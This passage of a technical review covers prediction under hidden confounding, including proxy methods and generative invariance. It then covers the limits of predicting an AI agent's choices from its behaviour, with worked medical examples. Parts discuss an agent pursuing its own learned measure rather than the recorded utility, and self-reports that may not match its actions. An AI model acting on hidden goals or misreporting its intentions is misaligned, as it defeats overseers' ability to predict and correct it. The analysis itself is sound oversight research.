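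A third source would allow a partial check. If it flagged 50% of these patients, half of them would be severely ill and the average stay should be 7 days. A different average would show that the class averages vary between hospitals. An average of 7 days would be reassuring, but it would not show that the target follows the same pattern.

The researchers can't check the rank condition directly either, because they don't observe the mixture matrix. Rahiminasab and colleagues recommend measuring how many distinct directions the observed proxy distributions span. This number can show that the sources are too similar, but it can't exceed the number of environments, so two sources look equally diverse whether there are two classes or ten. Without outcomes from the target, the researchers also can't confirm that the confounder affects the outcome there as it did at the sources.

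### What the proxy experiments show

Rahiminasab and colleagues tested their method, PQAL, on two fully simulated data sets and three that combined existing images or records with simulated confounders, proxies and outcomes. Each test had two sources, and PQAL began with 35 cases from each. It then made 60 queries, choosing cases where the distribution of the proxy was most uncertain. For 24 of these queries, it also received the outcome at the target.

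The table gives the mean squared error under the largest shift. The pooled network was trained on the source cases and the few labeled target cases together. The earlier proxy method assumes completeness. The last column gives the error of a model that received every outcome in the target pool.

| Data | Pooled network | Earlier proxy method | PQAL | All target outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, continuous proxy | 0.728 | 1.093 | 0.402 | 0.197 |
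| Simulated, discrete proxy | 0.279 | 0.411 | 0.222 | 0.110 |
| Images of simple shapes | 1.256 | 1.071 | 0.946 | 0.449 |
| Records of premature infants | 0.086 | 0.110 | 0.067 | 0.066 |
| US census records | 0.158 | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

PQAL had the lowest error of the three practical methods in every row. Under the smallest shift, one of the other two did slightly better on three of the data sets.

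These results do little to test the theorem, because the experiments did not meet its rank condition. The discrete proxy had four possible values, which created four latent equivalence classes, and the condition would require at least four sources for these. The continuous proxies created more classes. In three of the five data sets, the two sources were also nearly identical, with average confounder values of 0.33 and 0.35.

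The 24 target outcomes may explain much of PQAL's advantage. In the first data set, the average outcome is proportional to the covariate. By my calculation, a line through the origin fitted to 24 randomly chosen target cases alone would have an expected error of about 0.20 under the largest shift, half of PQAL's error. The line has an advantage because its form is chosen to match the true relationship, which PQAL has to learn. Still, the experiments should have included a comparison with a model trained only on the target outcomes.

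### Generative invariance

García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2024), in *Generative Invariance*, obtain a unique predictor without proxies or new experiments by assuming more about the model. As in the shift model, the outcome is βᵀX plus mean-zero noise. The covariates may change in any way between environments, as long as their covariance with the noise, the confounding covariance c, stays the same.

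The average outcome in each environment then equals βᵀ times the average covariates. If the vectors of average covariates span every dimension, these equations determine β, and the remaining covariance between covariates and outcome gives c. For a new patient with covariates x, the prediction is

βᵀx + cᵀV⁻¹(x − μ)

where μ and V are the mean and covariance matrix of the test environment's covariates. The second term uses the covariates as clues to the hidden confounder. If the assumptions hold, this is the best linear predictor for the test environment, so nobody has to set a limit on the shift or choose a tuning parameter.

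The method can even appear to identify the second drug's effect from the first two hospitals. Suppose that the average doses are 4 and 3 units at the first hospital and 6 and 3 at the second, and that blood pressure falls by 10 and 12 on average. The equations are

4β₁ + 3β₂ = 10

6β₁ + 3β₂ = 12

and their only solution is (1, 2). The extra information comes from leaving out the intercept, which amounts to assuming that patients who took neither drug would have no change in blood pressure on average. If their blood pressure would fall by 3 anyway, the second drug's effect is 1 instead of 2. The two hospitals' records can't tell us which is right. Our earlier calculations measured everything as deviations from the first hospital's averages, which allows for any intercept.

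With a single covariate and no intercept, one environment is enough to estimate β, because the estimate is the average outcome divided by the average covariate. This is a reason to use the estimate cautiously. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding*, note that adding an intercept raises the required number of environments to one more than the number of covariates. Estimation with instrumental variables requires the same number when environments differ only in their averages.

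Assuming that the confounding covariance, c, is constant can also give the wrong slope. In the one-drug example from the first section, c is 3. Suppose doses at a new hospital have a variance of 1.25. If its doctors respond to severity as before but otherwise vary the dose less, c is still 3 and the best slope is 1.4. If they respond only half as strongly to severity, c is 1.5 and the best slope is 0.2. The dosing records can be identical in both cases, but generative invariance gives a slope of 1.4 for both.

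The method can work very well when its assumptions hold. García Meixide and Ríos Insua simulated a single training source with no intercept and moved the covariate by 3 units in the test data. Their 95% prediction intervals contained 96% of the test outcomes, while the least-squares line and the causal line both predicted very poorly. The causal line failed because it doesn't use the information about the confounder contained in the covariate.

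This version of the method is Bayesian. As the average covariate in a single source approaches zero, the data provide less information about β, and the Bayesian estimate settles on the prior, while an ordinary estimate becomes erratic. García Meixide and Ríos Insua regard this stability as an advantage. But someone who sees only the final estimate could mistake the prior for evidence from the data, so the prior should be reported beside it.

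## Predicting an AI agent's decisions after a shift

The unknown causal model, which has so far described hospitals, cells or markets, can also describe what an AI agent expects to happen. Suppose an observer sees an agent's decisions and their results in one environment and wants to predict what it will do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate which decisions the observer can rule out.

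### Utility, beliefs and grounding

Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent acts as if it had a structural causal model of its surroundings and always chose the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. Utility is a number between 0 and 1 that the observer can also see, such as a training signal. A belief is any probability that follows from the agent's model. The model only has to match the agent's behavior, so the agent need not contain anything that looks like a set of equations.

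They also assume that the agent is grounded in the observed environment, which means that its model gives the correct joint distribution of all the observed variables there for every decision. Grounding is plausible if the agent learned by reinforcement learning in that environment, since it could try each decision and see what followed. But grounding doesn't require the agent's causal equations to be true. A grounded agent can have any model that is observationally equivalent to the true one.

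In the observed environment, these premises determine the agent's choice, because the observer can calculate each decision's expected utility from the data. After a shift, two grounded agents with different models may choose differently.

### Two models of the same patients

In the paper's main example, a medical agent chooses between two treatments, A and B. Utility is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. The records include each patient's blood pressure, coded as 0 or 1. A hidden variable divides the patients into five equal-sized groups and affects both their blood pressure and their response to treatment.

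Treatment A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so a grounded agent chooses B. Doctors then consider using the agent for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table shows which treatments work for each group under two models the agent might have.

| Group | Usual blood pressure | Works without the second drug, both models | Works with the second drug, first model | Works with the second drug, second model |
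|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | 0 | B only | Neither | A only |
| 3 | 0 | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | B only | A only |

Both models fit everything the observer has seen. With the second drug, the first model gives success rates of 20% for A and 80% for B, so an agent with this model keeps choosing B. The second model gives 80% for A and 40% for B, so an agent with that model switches to A.

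If the first model is true and the agent has the second, the agent will help 20% of these patients when it could have helped 80%. Its earlier record would not have distinguished it from an agent with the true model. Even an observer who knew the true effects of both treatments could not predict its choice, because the agent acts on its own model.

### Which decisions an observer can rule out

The preference gap between two decisions is the difference between their expected utilities under the agent's model. An agent is weakly predictable after a shift if at least one decision is suboptimal under every model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if only one decision could be optimal. The definitions coincide when the agent chooses between two treatments, but with ten, an observer might be able to rule out a dangerous treatment without knowing which of the others the agent will choose.

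The second drug makes no difference to the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already 1. Treatment B works for all of them, and treatment A works for half of them. The other 60% have never had a blood pressure of 1, so the agent's model may predict any result for them. The success rate is therefore between 0.4 and 1 for B, and between 0.2 and 0.8 for A.

The smallest possible preference gap of B over A is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the smallest possible gap of A over B is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The observer could rule out A if the first number were positive, or B if the second were positive. Since both are negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment. The data still narrow the possibilities, because without them each gap could be as low as −1. B could be better by up to 0.8 or worse by up to 0.4, but this doesn't make B the agent's probable choice, because the data don't show which of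 the models that fit them is more likely.

Theorem 1 of the paper gives the general rule for a shift that fixes some variables Z at a value z. Suppose the agent must decide in a context c, such as a patient's age group. Under decision d in the observed environment, let p be the share of cases where Z already equals z, let q be the share where Z equals z and the context is c, and let m be the mean utility in the cases that q counts. After the shift, the expected utility of d in context c lies between

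qm / (q + 1 − p)

and

(qm + 1 − p) / (q + 1 − p)

The agent is weakly predictable exactly when the lower bound for one decision exceeds the upper bound for another. With no context, q equals p and both denominators are 1, which gives the numbers above. The bounds are Manski's worst-case bounds applied to the agent's model, with the cases where Z had another value treated as the missing answers.

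Without a context, the observer can never rule out a decision if at most half of the cases already had Z = z, however different the observed results were, because the unseen cases could always outweigh the seen ones. In the medical example, the observer could rule out a decision only if more than two thirds of patients already had a blood pressure of 1, assuming the same success rates among them.

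Rare contexts make prediction harder. Suppose Z already equals z in 90% of cases, and that one decision succeeds in 90% of those and another in 30%. With no context, the observer can rule out the worse decision, because it succeeds at most 37% of the time and the better one at least 81%. In a context that covers a tenth of the cases with Z = z, the observer can't rule it out, because the worse decision's upper bound is 67% and the better one's lower bound is 43%. These bounds are wider because the theorem allows for fixing Z to move all the cases where Z didn't already equal z into this context. If the context is age, which blood pressure can't change, and the agent's model reflects this, the observer can avoid the problem by calculating the bounds within each age group.

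These calculations don't use the agent's actual choices. An observer could get the same bounds from a randomized trial of A and B that didn't involve the agent, by assuming that the agent's model fits the results. The observer would learn more from a single choice after the shift. If the agent gave A to patients on the second drug, the observer could reject every model in which B was better for them.

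### Shifts that the observer knows less about

Fixing a variable at a known value is a simple kind of shift. An agent might instead learn only that the causes of blood pressure will be different at a new hospital. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer then can't rule out any decision, whatever the data. For example, the agent might expect every patient's blood pressure to switch from high to low or from low to high. Nobody has seen how the treatments work in that case, so each preference gap could be anywhere from −1 to 1.

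Data on the new patients' covariates help if the agent has them too. Suppose the agent will treat older patients, 90% of whom have a blood pressure of 1. For these 90%, the paper's bounds imply that the gap of B over A is at least −0.55 and the gap of A over B is at least −1. According to the paper, its formula for this case isn't always sharp. Here the exact limits are about −0.56 and −0.89, so the observer still can't rule out either treatment.

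Observing a grounded agent in several environments can narrow the bounds. For example, if the shift fixes both blood pressure and diet, data from an environment that fixed only the diet are at least as informative as the original data. The observer can take the highest lower bound for one decision and the lowest upper bound for the other, even if they come from different environments. As with the two drugs earlier, the benefit depends on whether the environments vary the things that will change.

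### When the premises fail

Grounding is hard to verify from choices alone. An agent that expects success rates of 10% for A and 90% for B will choose B, and so will one that expects the true rates of 40% and 60%. If the observer assumes nothing about the agent's accuracy, the agent's model could predict almost anything after the shift.

Bellot and colleagues therefore consider approximately grounded agents, whose models' probabilities can differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, so no event's probability is off by more than 0.1. By sampling such distributions, they found minimum gaps of −0.55 and −0.88. The exact minimums are −0.6 and −0.9, because among patients with a blood pressure of 1, the model's probability that the favored treatment works could be 0.1 too low and its probability that the other treatment works could be 0.1 too high. Random sampling missed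 the worst case, as searches did for some of the bounds from causal diagrams.

An agent may also pursue something other than the recorded utility. The medical agent could have learned its own measure of health, which usually agrees with the recorded one. Suppose the observer knows that when the recorded outcome is good, the agent's own measure is good at least 90% of the time. The minimum gaps are then −0.64 and −0.82. Raising the 90% to 100% would only change them to −0.6 and −0.8, because the agent might also count some bad outcomes as good. With no known link between the two measures, the minimum gaps are −1.

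| What the observer assumes about the agent | Smallest gap of B over A | Smallest gap of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Grounded to within 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Own measure of health, 90% agreement on good outcomes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Grounded, and its model has no hidden common cause of blood pressure and outcome | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The last row assumes that there is no hidden common cause. The success rates among patients who already had a blood pressure of 1 then apply to everyone on the second drug. These rates are 50% for A and 100% for B, so the assumption lets us predict that the agent will choose B. But the assumption has to hold in the agent's model. It is false of the patients in this example, and an agent that had learned this could choose A.

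Some agents only roughly maximize utility. If an agent reliably rejects a decision only when another is better by more than a margin λ, the observer can rule the decision out only when the minimum gap exceeds λ. This doesn't cover agents that follow a different kind of rule, such as one Bellot and colleagues mention that is trained never to take actions people consider harmful, whatever the expected utility.

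Assuming that the agent is optimal also conflicts with the need for data. The observer needs results from both treatments to calculate the bounds, but an agent that always makes the best choice would never give A. Bellot and colleagues suggest that the agent may explore before it settles on a policy. If it never explored, the range for B's advantage would widen from [−0.4, 0.8] to [−0.6, 1]. If the records also left out blood pressure, the observer would learn nothing about B's advantage after the shift.

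The theorems assume unlimited data and a system without feedback loops. The paper illustrates them with this medical example rather than a trained agent. The theorems show what an observer could conclude if their premises held, but give no evidence about how often real agents satisfy those premises.

### Beliefs about fairness and harm

An observer might also want to know whether an agent expects its decisions to be unfair or harmful. Bellot and colleagues adapt a definition of fairness by Matt Kusner and colleagues. A decision is fair by this definition if a person's expected utility would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, defined for example by race or gender.

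Suppose a lending agent approves loans, and the mean utility for approved applicants in one group is 0.7. If those applicants had belonged to the other group, their mean utility could have been anything from 0 to 1, because nobody observes them in that group. Switching groups would therefore change their mean utility by somewhere between −0.7 and 0.3. This interval always has width 1 and always contains zero, so an observer can never conclude from the agent's behavior that it expects its decisions to be unfair, or that it expects them to be nearly fair.

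The paper proves that behavior is more informative about direct discrimination, which it defines as the effect of changing the group while holding all other variables fixed. But the bounds on direct discrimination also always contain zero, and they are wide for a particular profile of applicants. If 10% of people have the profile, the interval has width 1.9, out of a maximum of 2.

A decision harms a patient, by the paper's definition, if the patient would have done better under some default decision. With outcomes of 0 and 1, the expected harm is the share of patients who would do well under the default but not under the decision. The paper's bounds on this share are wrong as printed. If the default always works and the decision never does, the harm is 1, but the printed formula gives 0. It bounds the share of patients who would do well either way. The correct bounds follow from Tian and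 Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, which first appeared in 2000:

max(0, s₀ − s) ≤ harm ≤ min(s₀, 1 − s)

where s is the success rate of the decision and s₀ that of the default. If the medical agent chooses B and the default is A, before anyone takes the second drug, the harm is between 0 and 0.4. If the treatments don't affect blood pressure, calculating the bounds separately for each blood pressure narrows the range to between 0 and 0.2.

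The lower bound is positive only if the decision is worse on average than the default. An optimal, grounded agent would never choose such a decision if the default were available. So in the environment where it is grounded, these bounds can't show that the agent expects its preferred decision to harm anyone, though they can sometimes show that it expects little harm.

### Several rewards for the same behavior

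Bellot and colleagues assume that the observer knows the agent's utility but not its causal model. Research on inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes the opposite, that the observer knows how the environment responds to actions and must infer the agent's reward function from its behavior. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that many reward functions fit the same behavior even with unlimited data.

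For example, suppose treating a patient leads to recovery half the time and relapse half the time, while leaving the patient alone gives a guaranteed reward of 0.4. One agent gets a reward of 1 for a recovery and 0 for a relapse. Another gets −1 for a recovery and 2 for a relapse. Treatment has an expected reward of 0.5 for both agents, so both treat the patient. At a new clinic, treatment leads to recovery 90% of the time. Its expected reward is now 0.9 for the first agent, which still treats, and −0.7 for the second, which stops treating.

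Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is essentially unlimited. If an action's possible results have different probabilities in the new environment, then for any value we choose, some reward function fits the old behavior and gives the action that expected reward in the new environment. The proof requires rewards that depend on an action's result. If the reward depended only on the patient's current state and the action, the two agents in the example could not differ in this way.

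The ambiguity is often harmless if the environment stays the same. At the first clinic, treating the patient is the best action under either reward function, so someone choosing an action there doesn't need to know which one is right. Data from more than one environment can reduce the ambiguity. Watching the agents at a clinic where 80% of treated patients recover would distinguish them, since one would expect a reward of 0.8 from treating and the other −0.4.

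Even a small change can matter if rewards have no size limit. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study changes in the discount factor, the weight an agent gives to a reward one step later. Under a fixed discount factor, the agent's behavior stays the same if we give each state a number Φ and add to each reward the discounted Φ of the next state minus the Φ of the current one, because these additions cancel over time. If the discount factor then rises from 0.90 to 0.91, they no longer cancel exactly, and a state with Φ = 1,000 carries an extra penalty of 10 at each later visit. Since Φ has no upper limit, Skalse and Abate find that a reward function inferred under one discount factor can be as wrong as possible under another.

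The observer can also be wrong about how the agent chooses. An algorithm that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no such error. An algorithm that assumes the agent picks better actions more often, according to a particular formula, can still infer the correct optimal behavior from any agent that takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often. But neither algorithm tolerates an error about how the environment responds to actions. If the agent isn't grounded, its choices reflect a different environment from the one the observer assumes, and the observer can infer the wrong reward.

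### What access to the agent's internals could add

An observer can learn more from an agent's behavior by seeing it pursue many different goals. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that any agent able to generalize to a range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and shows how to extract this model from the agent's policy. If the medical agent could set blood pressure itself, its choices when pursuing such goals might show what it expects A and B to do afterwards. If it can't, a model that predicts the results of its own actions may contain no information about the second drug, as in the example.

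An observer could also ask the agent what it would do, but as Bellot and colleagues note, it isn't obvious that its answer would match its actions. Researchers with access to the agent's internals might not need to rely on its answer. If they could find where its network represents blood pressure, they could set that representation to 1 and see which outcome the network predicts for each treatment. Success rates of 20% and 80% would indicate the first model, and 80% and 40% the second. Access to the internals might also show whether the agent is grounded and whether it pursues the recorded utility or its own measure of health, neither of which the observer can establish from choices alone.

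There is some evidence that networks contain usable representations of this kind. Bellot and colleagues cite work by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network on moves from the board game Othello. They found that the network had developed an internal representation of the board and used it to predict legal moves in positions it had not seen. But a board position is much simpler than a belief about what a drug would do to patients who have never taken it. Researchers would also need to show that the representation they found guides the agent's decisions, since a network can contain information it doesn't use.

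Examining an agent's internals might not answer every question about its beliefs. The medical agent's choice depends only on how often each treatment works, so it would choose B whether its model implied that B harms none of the patients or 20% of them. If the network never computes what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment, it may not represent either figure.
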